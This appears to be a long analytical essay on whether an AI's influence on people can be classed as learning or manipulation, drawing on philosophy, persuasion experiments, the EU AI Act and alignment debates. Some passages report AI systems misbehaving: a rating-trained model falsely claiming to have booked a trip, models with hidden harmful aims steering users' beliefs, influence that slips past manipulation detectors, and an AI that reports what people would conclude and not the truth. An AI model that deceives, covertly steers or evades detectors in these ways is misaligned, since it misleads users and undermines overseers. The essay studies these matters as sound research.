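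The report treats the average as a presumption that a good argument can overturn. Normal air deserves extra weight because it is closest to the conditions humans are adapted to. That it would happen if the AI did nothing isn't reason enough, because other people may be manipulating you in that future.

The conclusion shareholders draw from an honest report could also look rare. Suppose 90% of the weight goes to actions that leave them uninformed and 10% to actions that tell them about the emissions. Under the penalty score, uninformed shareholders value expansion at 100 and a clean-up at 70, while informed ones value them at 50 and 60. The averages are 95 for expansion and 69 for a clean-up, so expansion scores higher even though informed shareholders prefer a clean-up.

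Honest answers are supposed to prevent this. Each future self can ask the AI what the plants emit and get a true answer, even if the AI acted differently in that self's past. If they all ask, they all value a clean-up at 60 and expansion at 50, and the report no longer looks strange. The selves who never saw the paperclip advertisement can also ask what the paperclip world is like, but the answer only confirms that they don't want it. The rule can therefore separate learning from manipulation when an honest answer can convey what was learned. It works less well for the visit to the flooded town. If the visit changed what a shareholder cares about and not what they believe, no answer will persuade the other selves, and they may outvote the one who went.

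The rule can also feel like a loss of control. If the persuasive advertisement had somehow reached you, you would ask for paperclips and the AI would refuse, because most of the people you might have become would not want them. The commenter concedes that this feels less empowering than an AI that does what your actual future self likes. But you would approve of the AI's actions in most of the ways your life might have gone.

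Christiano and colleagues say the idea was their best guess at the time and that formalizing it raises many complications. To protect people from other manipulators, the AI would have to consider what those manipulators might have done instead, and it isn't clear that an AI could answer such questions. The commenter expects the scheme to give terrible results for extremely capable AI if people only ever delegate to future humans, but thinks it could work in practice because people could hand over to a well-aligned AI before reaching that point.

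This approach also depends on the AI giving honest answers, which the report treats as an unsolved problem. Developers can train a model on questions whose answers people can check. In training, a model that reports the information it has scores the same as one that reports what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. Their answers differ only when people are mistaken. If the AI has learned to report what the shareholders would conclude, it will tell every future self who asks about the plants that they are clean.

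## Whether the influence works by deception, concealment or bypassing reason

The criteria so far mostly concern why an AI influences people, where they end up, or whether they accept the result. An evaluator could instead look at the means of influence. Lying to the shareholders seems manipulative and showing them accurate measurements doesn't, regardless of how either affects their vote. Philosophers have tried to say what manipulative means have in common, usually with people in mind rather than machines.

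*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) begins with Irving, who has failed to give Tonya good reasons for doing what he wants. He can still exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement. People could reasonably call any of these manipulation. None is rational persuasion, and none is coercion, which works by force or by leaving someone no reasonable alternative. Defining manipulation to include all these tactics but exclude harmless influence is hard.

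### Bypassing reason

One view is that manipulation bypasses reason. The best example is subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it. A cinema flashes "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience buys Coke without thinking about it. Real subliminal messages almost certainly don't work this well, but if they did, few people would hesitate to call them manipulation.

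On this strict reading, none of Irving's tactics is manipulation, because Tonya is still thinking about what to do. A looser reading counts every influence that isn't rational as manipulation. That includes making Tonya feel guilty, but also showing a graphic warning about smoking or wearing a smart suit to a job interview. We could count emotional appeals as rational when the emotion is fitting, but then, as with the finer causal graph, we'd have to say which emotions are fitting.

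A manipulator can also use a person's reasoning. In an example from the philosophical literature, a politician called Jones works biblical references into his speeches so that religious voters will think he is like them. His plan depends on the voters inferring this from what they hear. Giving shareholders invented emissions figures works in much the same way, since they have to understand the figures and see why they matter.

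Some philosophers therefore say that manipulators interfere with how people respond to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Massimo Renzo, who thinks manipulators exploit people's ability to reason to get them to do something they have no good reason to do, or to do the right thing for the wrong reason. This account covers the invented figures, but whether it covers the mocking letters depends on what counts as a reason. Suppose a shareholder's only reason to cut emissions is that she cares about the climate. If the letters remove that concern, they also remove the reason, and her vote for expansion is a sound response to the reasons she has left. An evaluator who says the letters interfered has to hold that she still had a reason to care, or that her earlier concern still counts.

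### Inducing a mistake

Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a broader version of deception, which gives someone a false belief. Beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards, and a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. In the classic case, Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago gives Othello false beliefs, as well as suspicions and a jealousy that nothing Othello's wife has done would justify.

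On this account, the investor letters could be manipulative even if every sentence in them is true. They make readers embarrassed about a worry that may be sensible, and they keep their attention on one failed forecast when the plants' emissions matter far more to the vote.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulating someone means trying to give them a state of mind that the manipulator considers faulty, or one that is in fact faulty. A conspiracy theorist who believes his own theory doesn't manipulate people under the first definition but may under the second. Neither definition is easy to apply to an AI. Under the first, an evaluator has to find out what the AI considers faulty, if it considers anything faulty at all. Under the second, the evaluator has to know what the right state of mind is, for example how worried people ought to be about 50 units of emissions.

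Nagging is a counterexample to both. If Irving asks Tonya for the same thing forty times and she gives in, she needn't have acquired any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Emotional blackmail can also work without trickery, since Irving may really intend to sulk and Tonya may be right to expect it. These tactics work by pressure. Some philosophers define manipulation as trickery or pressure, but that doesn't explain why one word covers both.

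Noggle replied in 2025 that pressure also works through a mistake, because the person gives in against their own better judgement, like someone who takes another drink while thinking they shouldn't. The "Mistake Account" defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, either in a state of mind or in a choice. This fits Tonya's case if she gives in and is annoyed with herself, but it fits less well if she calmly decides that an evening of peace is worth more than getting her way.

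### Keeping the influence hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that to manipulate someone is to intentionally and covertly influence their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own decision. Lying is one kind of manipulation, but a manipulator can also play on desires, emotions or mental shortcuts.

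Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 report in an Australian newspaper that Facebook could work out from teenagers' activity when they were feeling stressed, silly or useless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. If a company did, a girl might see an advertisement for a diet when she felt worst about herself, without knowing why. She would feel "played" if she found out, and Susser and colleagues consider that feeling the mark of manipulation. People who are persuaded or coerced usually know it at the time.

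But some manipulation is done openly. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects cases from other philosophers and adds new ones. A father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. A man drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, openly hoping that she'll relapse and lose a promotion to him. Zaire, an expert in online advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why, tries to ignore them, and still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

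Susser and colleagues suspect that most open guilt-tripping is a failed attempt at hidden guilt-tripping. Once people know that someone is trying to influence them, they can take that into account when they decide. This is often true, but the advertisements affect Zaire even though she tries to do this.

Klenk also objects that whether someone manipulates shouldn't depend on how alert the victim is. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer notices, the hidden-influence view implies that the salesman didn't manipulate him, though he behaved no better than if the buyer had missed it. The view may also encourage governments to teach the public to spot tricks instead of stopping the people who use them. Susser and colleagues could require only that the manipulator try to hide the influence, but the father in the New York case doesn't try to hide his.

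An AI could easily pass a test for concealment by disclosing its intent. It could begin each investor letter with "This letter is meant to make you feel silly for worrying", then carry on as before.

### Not caring what the method reveals

Klenk's own proposal looks at how the manipulator chooses a method. Someone acts manipulatively towards you if and only if

1. they aim for you to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and
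2. they disregard whether the method reveals to you any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator would have used the same method even if it had shown you no reasons. For example, a car salesman may honestly believe that a car suits you, but he is still manipulative if he appeals to your pride because that sells cars, without caring whether it helps you see why you should want this one. Klenk first called this carelessness but later changed the term to indifference, explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" made people picture someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care.

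This account fits AI systems quite well. A model that learns from users' ratings, like those in the earlier section on incentives, keeps whatever wording gets good ratings, whether or not it reveals a reason. An evaluator could test for this indifference by changing which messages work. For example, if an AI sends clear emissions figures when they win votes, the evaluator could place it among simulated shareholders who respond better to ridicule. If the AI switches to ridicule, it was not choosing the figures for what they revealed.

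The definition is broad enough to cover a rescuer who shouts "Run!" as a dam bursts and would shout anything that made people run. It can also cover a parent who doesn't care whether a toddler understands why they should wear a coat. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children and suspects that this is often fine, because this account doesn't define manipulation as wrong. An evaluator would then need a second test to identify which cases are objectionable.

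Klenk's definition also has a gap, because its second condition mentions only reasons for what the manipulator wants. An AI that wants a clean-up could carefully show the shareholders every good reason for one and never mention the 200 jobs that would be lost. It isn't indifferent to whether they see reasons, so the definition doesn't count it as manipulative, though many people would say it was steering them with selected truths.

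The accounts disagree about some of the influences an AI could have on the shareholders:

| What the AI does | Induces a faulty state of mind? | Hidden? | Bypasses reason? | Indifferent to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the emissions so that people understand them | No | No | No | No |
| Invents evidence | Yes | Yes | No, people reason from it | Yes |
| Sends mocking letters and admits their purpose | Yes, if the worry was reasonable | No | Partly | Yes |
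| Reports the emissions only because it wins votes | No | No | No | Yes |

The reports in the first and last rows could be identical word for word. Only Klenk's account distinguishes them, and an evaluator applying it has to know how the AI chose what to write.

### Four things to look for in an AI

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, apply this literature to AI systems that may manipulate people without any human intending it. They describe four dimensions that a definition of manipulation could use and how someone might measure each, but they don't offer a definition.

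The first is incentives, which earlier sections covered. A system may have an incentive to influence people and never act on it, or it can learn to manipulate without one by imitating the people who wrote its training data. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn.

They say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind, and they stress that designers remain responsible for what it does. Under one definition they discuss, a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected the action to serve its goals at least as well as any alternative. To check the last condition, an evaluator needs to know what the system expects and wants, and both are hard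 to find in a language model. An evaluator can instead change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether it adapts. If the shareholders stopped reading letters and started watching videos, and the AI then began to make mocking videos, it would look as if it had been planning for the effect all along.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the AI is trying to change them. Asking them may not measure it accurately, because they can be wrong about how a system works, and so can its designers. The question may also influence their answers, because people tend to agree with whatever a survey suggests. Carroll and colleagues propose measuring how well people understand the system instead. Someone who can predict what a recommender will show next is at least harder to influence without their knowledge.

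The last dimension is harm. One definition counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. This requires a baseline, so the problems with baselines apply here too. Some apparent manipulation is also not clearly harmful. Far more people register as organ donors when the form signs them up by default, partly because changing a default takes effort. Some would call this manipulation for a good end, while others would say it harms people a little by bypassing their judgement.

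Incentive, concealment, harm and intent can differ in how hard they are to establish. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model to please simulated users, and it falsely claimed to have booked a trip. The ratings gave it an incentive to do this, the user couldn't see that the booking had failed, and the user ended up without the trip. An evaluator would have trouble establishing intent, however, because the reasons such a model writes down aren't reliable.

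### When an AI could convince people of anything

We might be able to judge a kind of conversation by what an AI could do with it, without examining each message. Stuart Armstrong suggests such a test in a comment under his 2017 post *Hacking humans*, replying to a user who asked whether an AI that "hacks" people would be so different from a charismatic human. He says that we often judge methods of persuasion by how well they work. We accept a quiet twenty-minute chat, but consider it brainwashing to keep someone awake for twenty days while repeating the same message. An AI might get the same results as brainwashing from the quiet chat alone.

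Persuasion can't be bad merely because it works, as Armstrong accepts, since a university also changes students' minds. The narrower, formal objection is that if an AI can, under some conditions, convince any human of any belief, then those conditions don't limit the AI's power, and the process is unlikely to track the truth.

Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose an onlooker gives a probability of 0.3 to the plants being dirty, which is odds of 3 to 7, and then hears that the AI has convinced the shareholders that they are. The onlooker's new odds are

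3/7 × P(AI convinces them | dirty) / P(AI convinces them | clean).

If the AI would convince the shareholders 90% of the time when the plants are dirty and 10% of the time when they are clean, the odds that the plants are dirty rise to 27 to 7, or 79%. If it would convince them 90% of the time either way, the onlooker should stay at 30%, because the shareholders' certainty is then no evidence about the plants.

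The test applies to a setting, such as an hour of text chat, so even an honest AI could use a setting that fails. People might then come to believe true things, but they would be relying on the AI's honesty rather than their own ability to resist a bad argument. Armstrong also says that a setting that fails the test is unsafe, but one that passes may be unsafe too. For example, a setting would pass if an AI could use it to convince anyone of a thousand dangerous falsehoods, but not that two and two make five.

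Current AI systems are far from able to convince everyone of any claim. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI was told to either strengthen or weaken people's political views. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could raise it. On narrower subjects, AI can change beliefs in both directions. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that talking to an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and in 2026 that language models can also convince people to believe them. So a change of mind after such a conversation isn't in itself a sign that the person has learned something.

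### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

An evaluator can try Armstrong's test on emissions because the plants' emissions can be measured. The researcher Wei Dai worries about questions where nobody can check the answer, in a comment on Christiano's *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story* (2021), a fictional account of how humans might lose control of AI. Dai imagines someone telling an AI assistant to talk to Christiano, perhaps over a long period, until he adopts a particular ideology or moral theory. The AI would imitate an ordinary conversation about philosophy, but might lead him to a false conclusion by a step that neither he nor his own AI could recognise as an error.

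Dai thinks they would need to have solved metaphilosophy to recognise it, which means knowing what kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions about philosophical questions. In a later post, *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai lists AI-powered manipulation among several problems and thinks at least one of them probably can't be brought to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades.

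Christiano replies that it takes about as much skill to recognise a manipulative message as to produce one. Suppose the attacker's AI drafts several plausible replies and always sends the one that most favours a conclusion, *X*. A defender with an equally capable AI can predict the same effects. Say that half of all plausible replies lean towards *X*. An attacker who drafts four will have at least one that leans that way 15 times in 16. The chance that ten replies in a row lean towards *X* is then about 52%, compared with 1 in 1,024 for an ordinary speaker. After a few exchanges, the defender can notice that the replies lean towards *X* more often than expected.

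But the defender sees only the replies that arrive, not the ones the attacker discarded. If *X* is true, an honest speaker's replies will also lean towards it. Christiano grants that a defender may then be unable to tell a selected conversation from one in which good reasoning leads to *X*. He expects this mainly where the right answer depends on things that other people know but the defender and their AI don't.

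Dai also considers a filter that flags any opinion a person wouldn't naturally have reached. The filter would have to predict how an unmanipulated person's views develop. If its predictions were poor, friends' filters might block someone's new idea about ethics as a sign of manipulation. People couldn't easily meet to improve the filters either, since each would suspect the others of trying to corrupt them.

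Armstrong's test still has some use here, because an evaluator can apply it without knowing whether *X* is true. The evaluator has the AI argue for *X* with some people and against it with others, as in the earlier check on convergence. An AI that can convince people only of *X* is harder to judge, because *X* may be true, or people may have a weakness that makes them prone to believe it.

### What experiments on persuasion measure

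Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how far people's opinions move, and the effects are large compared with those of human persuaders. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people. The models beat standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a study in which AI outdid every group of human persuaders, including elite debaters. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed how far each of their conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters improved, but none did better than the AI.

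The debaters could learn some of what gave the AI its advantage, which suggests that part of the advantage is ordinary skill. The scale measures only how much opinions changed, so the result doesn't show whether that skill lies in finding good arguments or in exploiting listeners.

In three survey experiments from 2025, 76,977 people each talked to one of 19 language models that had been instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. The models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but the training and prompting methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This doesn't necessarily mean that false claims persuade better than true ones, because a model pushed to produce many facts may run out of true ones. A conversation full of evidence can therefore look like learning and still leave people misinformed, so evaluators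 need to have the claims checked.

Hidden influence could also have a smaller effect than open influence. Suppose one chatbot spends two months slipping arguments for a clean-up into shareholders' conversations about other things, and moves their opinions by 2 points. Another tells them it wants to persuade them, and moves their opinions by 10 points in a single conversation. A penalty proportional to the size of the change would be five times as large for the open chatbot. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, however, only the first chatbot would be manipulative, because it hid what it was doing.

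Telling people where a message comes from may not protect them either. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policies moved opinions by almost 10 points. Labeling them as written by an AI or by a human expert made no difference, even though most people believed the label. The label disclosed who wrote the message but not why, so the writer's aim could still be hidden.

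In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied hidden aims in everyday advice. Their dataset, PUPPET, covers 1,035 people from the United States and Britain. Each person chose a practical question, such as whether to start investing, and filled in a questionnaire about their background, values and personality. They then rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. They rated the statement again after five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o.

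Unknown to the participants, the model had a harmful aim, a helpful one, or none. A harmful aim might be to encourage unnecessary spending, and a helpful one to point out cheaper options. In half of the six conditions, the model also used the questionnaire to tailor its advice. The researchers told all the participants about the hidden aims afterwards.

Beliefs moved by an average of 3.3 points, but the median was close to zero and the standard deviation was about 22. Many people's beliefs hardly changed, while others' changed a lot, some of them in the opposite direction.

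The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation with prompts from four earlier systems for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Only one of the nine scores, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, was related to how far people's beliefs had moved, and only weakly (a correlation of 0.137). The others, which covered things like truthfulness, fairness and manipulative language, had correlations between about −0.05 and 0.04. Models did better when asked to predict the person's new rating directly, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5, but they misjudged the average shift. GPT-4o predicted 2.0 points and Llama-3.1-70B predicted 6.1.

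Shen and colleagues don't conclude that the detectors are bad at detecting manipulative language. Such language doesn't always change people's minds, and a subtle conversation can change them without triggering a detector. They also describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which an AI with a hidden harmful objective moved people towards harmful options nearly as effectively without explicit psychological tactics as with them. A detector that looks for known tactics could miss an AI like that.

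PUPPET is limited because each person had only one session, on a fairly low-stakes question, and reported their own beliefs. The word "manipulative" is also harder to apply when the AI's aim is helpful. An AI that secretly steers people towards cheaper options is still hiding its influence, even if they would be grateful for it.

An evaluator should measure the AI's accuracy, covertness and effect separately. Accuracy can be measured by checking the AI's claims. To estimate covertness, the evaluator can ask people what they think the AI was trying to do and compare their answers with its instructions or training, though people have trouble answering this question. The effect can be measured by comparing people's ratings before and after the conversation with those of a group that talked about something else. Suppose two AIs each move shareholders 10 points towards supporting a clean-up. For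 the first, 95% of its claims are true and most readers can say what it was arguing for. For the second, only 60% are true and hardly any readers can say what it was arguing for. The two AIs have the same effect but differ greatly in accuracy and covertness, which are more informative here than the size of the shift.

### How a law and a company draw the line

Legislators and developers have had to choose wording without waiting for philosophers to agree. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise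 have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

This wording reflects most of the philosophical accounts. Subliminal techniques are the standard example of bypassing reason, and deceptive techniques induce false beliefs. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This resembles part of Susser and colleagues' definition, but the ban doesn't require concealment. Article 5 doesn't itself define "manipulative", so a court considering the mocking letters would have to decide whether ridicule counts as manipulative.

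Of the four dimensions in Carroll and colleagues, the article relies most on harm. Under the article, an effect on behaviour can count in place of an aim, which helps when nobody can determine a system's aims. The article does not cover training incentives. It also concerns decisions, so if the letters made shareholders stop caring about the climate in a year with no vote, it would be hard to identify a decision the letters had distorted.

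Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, sets a different standard. Claude shouldn't influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency. It may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This is close to Noggle's idea that an emotion can suit a situation or fail to, and it leaves Claude to judge how much alarm a given level of emissions deserves. The constitution treats concealment as a warning sign rather than the definition of manipulation. Claude should suspect that something is wrong if it wouldn't be comfortable telling people how it is influencing them, or if it expects they'd be upset to find out.

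Article 5 and the constitution would probably lead to different verdicts on an AI that invents evidence to persuade shareholders to approve a clean-up that leaves everyone better off. The deception changes the shareholders' decision, but Article 5 wouldn't apply without significant harm. The constitution has no such condition, so Claude would break it as soon as it made up the evidence.

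## Whether learning and manipulation can be defined apart at all

Article 5 and Anthropic's constitution both leave it to someone to judge which influence is manipulative. A good enough definition would make that judgement easier, and each criterion so far is an attempt at one. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes suspects that no such definition exists, because the everyday idea of manipulation is based on a false picture of how people choose.

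### Tracing an act back to someone's will

People often treat their own feelings as properties of things, as when they call a birthday exciting, and Byrnes thinks they do the same with surprise. When people repeatedly fail to predict what a person or animal will do, the unpredictability seems to be a property of the creature rather than a result of their own ignorance. If the behaviour still leads reliably to one result, they say the creature wants that result. For example, someone watching a friend drink coffee can't predict each movement of the hand, but can predict that the cup will reach the mouth.

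People picture themselves in the same way, as selves whose uncaused wants start their actions. Discovering what caused a want then seems to take something away from the self. For example, an empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, and a person who learns that ghrelin made them want lunch may feel slightly controlled by it.

Byrnes argues that people decide whether someone has been manipulated by tracing the causes of an act back until they reach a will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the causes seem to run back through Ahmed to Bob's will, which makes Ahmed Bob's instrument. People assign blame similarly, so if Bob tricks Ahmed into robbing a bank, they hold Bob at least partly responsible.

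But the chain of causes has no natural end, because Bob's wishes had causes too. When the shareholders vote for a clean-up after an honest report, their vote depends on the AI's decision to send the report, just as it would if the AI had invented the evidence. People trace the vote back to the shareholders if the report was honest and back to the AI if the evidence was invented, but the chain of causes alone gives no reason to treat the two cases differently.

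Byrnes expects this to matter more as AI gets better at predicting people. Someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't ask whether the rocks are expressing themselves, and an AI that understood people equally well might see their deepest wishes as one more thing that responds to circumstances, including what the AI tells them. People get by with a faulty picture of people, just as someone walking at night can believe the moon is following them without coming to harm. But an engineer planning a flight to the moon uses physics instead. Byrnes fears that a capable AI would likewise plan with its accurate model of people, and that the idea of manipulation would exist only in a cruder model it no longer used.

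This last step is open to doubt. A doctor who knows exactly how a medicine and a poison act on the body can still tell them apart. Similarly, an AI that knew every cause of the shareholders' vote could still see that one chain of causes included a measurement and another included an invented figure.

A person whose choices are predictable can still be making decisions. *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a philosophy paper, contrasts predicting that you will lose a game with deciding to lose it. You predict a loss from evidence that your opponent is better, but you decide to lose because of a reason to lose. Similarly, an AI might correctly predict a shareholder's vote from her past votes, but she decides how to vote by thinking about emissions, and her reasons are still relevant.

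Byrnes's psychological account is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says it partly reflects mainstream Western culture. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it alone. Byrnes tells one critic that the discussion of free will is meant to open readers to the possibility that manipulation has no good definition. Few people could define a sock mathematically, yet the word almost certainly refers to something real. Byrnes doesn't think we can assume the same about manipulation. The main evidence is a survey of failed definitions, which shows that defining manipulation is hard but not that it is impossible.

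### Words for approval and disapproval

"Counsel" and "manipulation" may also partly express how the speaker feels about an interaction. Byrnes observes that people tend to say "counsel" when it seems good and "manipulation" when it seems bad. Two shareholders could agree on every fact about the mocking letters and still disagree about which word applies, because one of them thinks climate worries deserve mockery.

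Byrnes says that people who are good at changing what others want generally use the skill and call it inspiration or charismatic leadership. The famous book *How to Win Friends and Influence People* uses the word "influence" in its title rather than "manipulate". An AI that wanted to avoid manipulation could likewise describe whatever it was doing as helpful counsel.

Still, the words "learning" and "manipulation" can't express only approval or disapproval. A shareholder who praised a report as good advice will usually take that back if she finds out that the AI made up the figures. Her approval depends on facts about the report, which an evaluator can investigate.

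### What a "True Name" has to withstand

Byrnes concludes that manipulation probably has no "True Name", or none that would help with alignment. In a 2022 post, *Why Agent Foundations?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth defines a True Name as a mathematical formulation of a concept that keeps working as intended even under heavy optimisation. Most measures don't, and as an example Wentworth retells a story about Soviet planners who rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless nails. When they rewarded total weight instead, they got lumps of steel.

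Wentworth's example of a True Name comes from secure electronics. Suppose a device leaks a radio signal, *R*, and its designers don't want an eavesdropper to learn anything about an internal signal, *S*. Requiring zero correlation between the two isn't enough. If *S* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and *R* = *S*², the correlation is zero because the positive and negative values cancel, yet an eavesdropper who picks up *R* = 0 knows that *S* is 0.

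A safer requirement is zero mutual information, where

I(*S*; *R*) = Σ P(*s*, *r*) log₂ [P(*s*, *r*) / (P(*s*)P(*r*))].

This is about 0.92 bits for the device above. It is zero only if observing *R* never changes the probabilities of *S*, in which case no eavesdropper can learn anything from the leak. A rule that every sentence in an investor letter must be true is more like the correlation rule, because it blocks the most obvious trick but leaves an AI free to find others.

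A commenter objects that nobody can ever confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. In the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth replies that the problem is how a measure generalises, not whether it is approximate. To see why, let *u* be what we want and *v* the measure that the AI maximises, and suppose they never differ by more than ε for any action. If action *a* scores best on *v* and action *b* is really best, then

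*u*(*a*) ≥ *v*(*a*) − ε ≥ *v*(*b*) − ε ≥ *u*(*b*) − 2ε.

If the measure is never off by more than 1 point, the AI's choice is at most 2 points worse than the best one. The danger comes from a measure that is accurate on every case people have checked but badly wrong on a strange case that the AI finds by searching.

### Vague, undefined or useless

People in this debate can conflate three claims: that the concept of manipulation is vague, that it has no exact definition, and that it can't guide an AI.

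The concept is certainly vague, since the tuned emissions test and the father's guilt-tripping are both borderline cases. But a vague concept can have an exact replacement, as when the law replaces the everyday notion of "adult" with a minimum age. Such a replacement would fit some borderline cases badly, which might not matter if it remained reliable under optimisation.

A concept can also guide people before anyone has defined it. Wentworth points out that one-time pads, which encrypt a message with a random key, seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. Competition and reputation got factories to make decent nails before there was a robust mathematical theory of markets. But people got encryption and markets disastrously wrong many times, because without the theory they had a hard time telling which parts of a design mattered. With a powerful AI, they might not notice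 such a mistake until it was too late.

Even an exact definition of manipulation might not be enough to keep an AI from manipulating people. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, which biologists can define fairly precisely, yet people use condoms. Similarly, an AI could know a perfect definition of manipulation and still have goals that take no account of it.

Byrnes is mainly worried about guidance, and about a hypothetical brain-like AI that cares a lot about how the future turns out and is much better than people at shaping it. Even if Byrnes is right about that AI, the concept could still be good enough for an evaluator reading transcripts from a weaker one.

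### Wanting without an uncaused will

Harms, who proposed the do-nothing baseline, thinks Byrnes rejects too much, because control theory can describe wanting without any uncaused will. A system controls for something if it acts to shrink the gap between how things are and some reference level, as a thermostat does with temperature. This description still holds when we ask what caused the system to have that reference level.

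This sharpens Harms's earlier distinction between a person's model of the world and their judgement of outcomes. An honest report raises the shareholders' estimate of emissions above their reference level, so they vote to close the gap. The mocking letters close the gap by raising the reference level instead.

*Closed Loop*, a publication on control theory, gives the example of a baby with a fever. The fever raises the baby's reference temperature, so a room that was comfortable before is now too cold. The baby now wants a warmer room, but nobody has manipulated it. Like Harms's baseline rule, control theory can identify what changed in a person but not whether the change was objectionable.

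Byrnes replies that a muddled everyday concept can be close to a well-defined one that captures much of what people mean by it, and that arguing over whether the two are "really" the same is pointless. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a version of free will compatible with causes in a 1984 book but, according to Byrnes, wrote in a new preface in 2015 that perhaps he should have dropped the term. Harms agrees that the word "wanting" has messy associations but thinks much of the ordinary picture can be saved with some work. So Byrnes and Harms disagree less about wanting than about how much else can be saved.

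Another commenter defines deception using only beliefs and preferences. One party says false or partly true things that predictably give the other false beliefs, and the other then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first party's preferences. Byrnes answers that a single example may not mention free will, but that people have absorbed the idea over a lifetime and it affects how they think about manipulation. The commenter's definition still makes sense if every wish has a cause, which is a good reason to think that at least some of these concepts don't need an uncaused will. The definition covers the invented evidence, but not letters that remove a concern without creating a false belief, or the tuned test, which leaves the shareholders believing exactly what the result supports.

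Another proposal uses an evolutionary standard, under which persuasion is counsel if it helps the listener pass on their genes, and manipulation if it hurts the listener's chances of doing so and improves the persuader's. By that standard, a doctor whose fees help her raise her own children manipulates every patient she persuades to use contraception.

### Minds made of parts

Wentworth gives a more ambitious reply in a comment on Byrnes's post. The best argument Wentworth knows for the existence of general intelligence is that problems break down into smaller problems. A natural design for a general problem-solver would pass each smaller problem to another copy of itself. A copy could often do its own job better by overwriting another copy's goal with its own, so that both worked on the same problem. If the copies kept doing this, the whole system would never finish anything complicated.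 So any working general intelligence must somehow stop its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses that there is one natural way to do this, that many different minds would arrive at it, and that people may already use it without being able to describe it.

Wentworth admits that this is frustrating, because it suggests that a definition exists without saying what it is.

Byrnes doubts that human minds have parts in the required sense. Suppose you want to look nice tonight and your wool sweater is wet. Drying it on the highest heat would be fast but would shrink it. While you think about the dryer, your wish to look nice stays at the back of your mind. Wentworth replies that the real risk is becoming so absorbed in drying the sweater that you forget why you wanted it dry, which does happen to people. Byrnes agrees, but says people usually notice later and learn from it.

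Other commenters think there is still something to explain. Someone planning to buy food may tie a string round a finger as a reminder, but probably wouldn't consider making themselves vomit so that they'll be hungrier and buy more, even though both plans would influence their later self. Another commenter expects that parts which discovered tricks for overwriting goals would first protect themselves against those tricks. The remaining influence would look like ordinary argument, with evidence and open disagreement, because a good reasoner wouldn't want to become immune to that. This is probably the most useful version of the reply, since it at least describes what acceptable influence would look like. But it depends on what a reasoner would choose to protect itself from, so it is similar to the earlier test of endorsement.

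It is also unclear whether a rule for the parts of one mind would protect people from an AI. Wentworth and David Lorell illustrate a related idea with a restaurant in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025). A chef who bakes a cake for the good of the restaurant leaves clean plates for the other chefs and tells them where the eggs are. A commenter objects that these chefs all want the restaurant to succeed, and that an AI with other goals would have no reason to respect people's. The response is that many different final goals may lead to much the same constraints, so an AI that kept to them would get along with people whatever they wanted. The commenter finds this interesting but expects hard constraints to be either easy to evade or so strict that the AI could hardly act.

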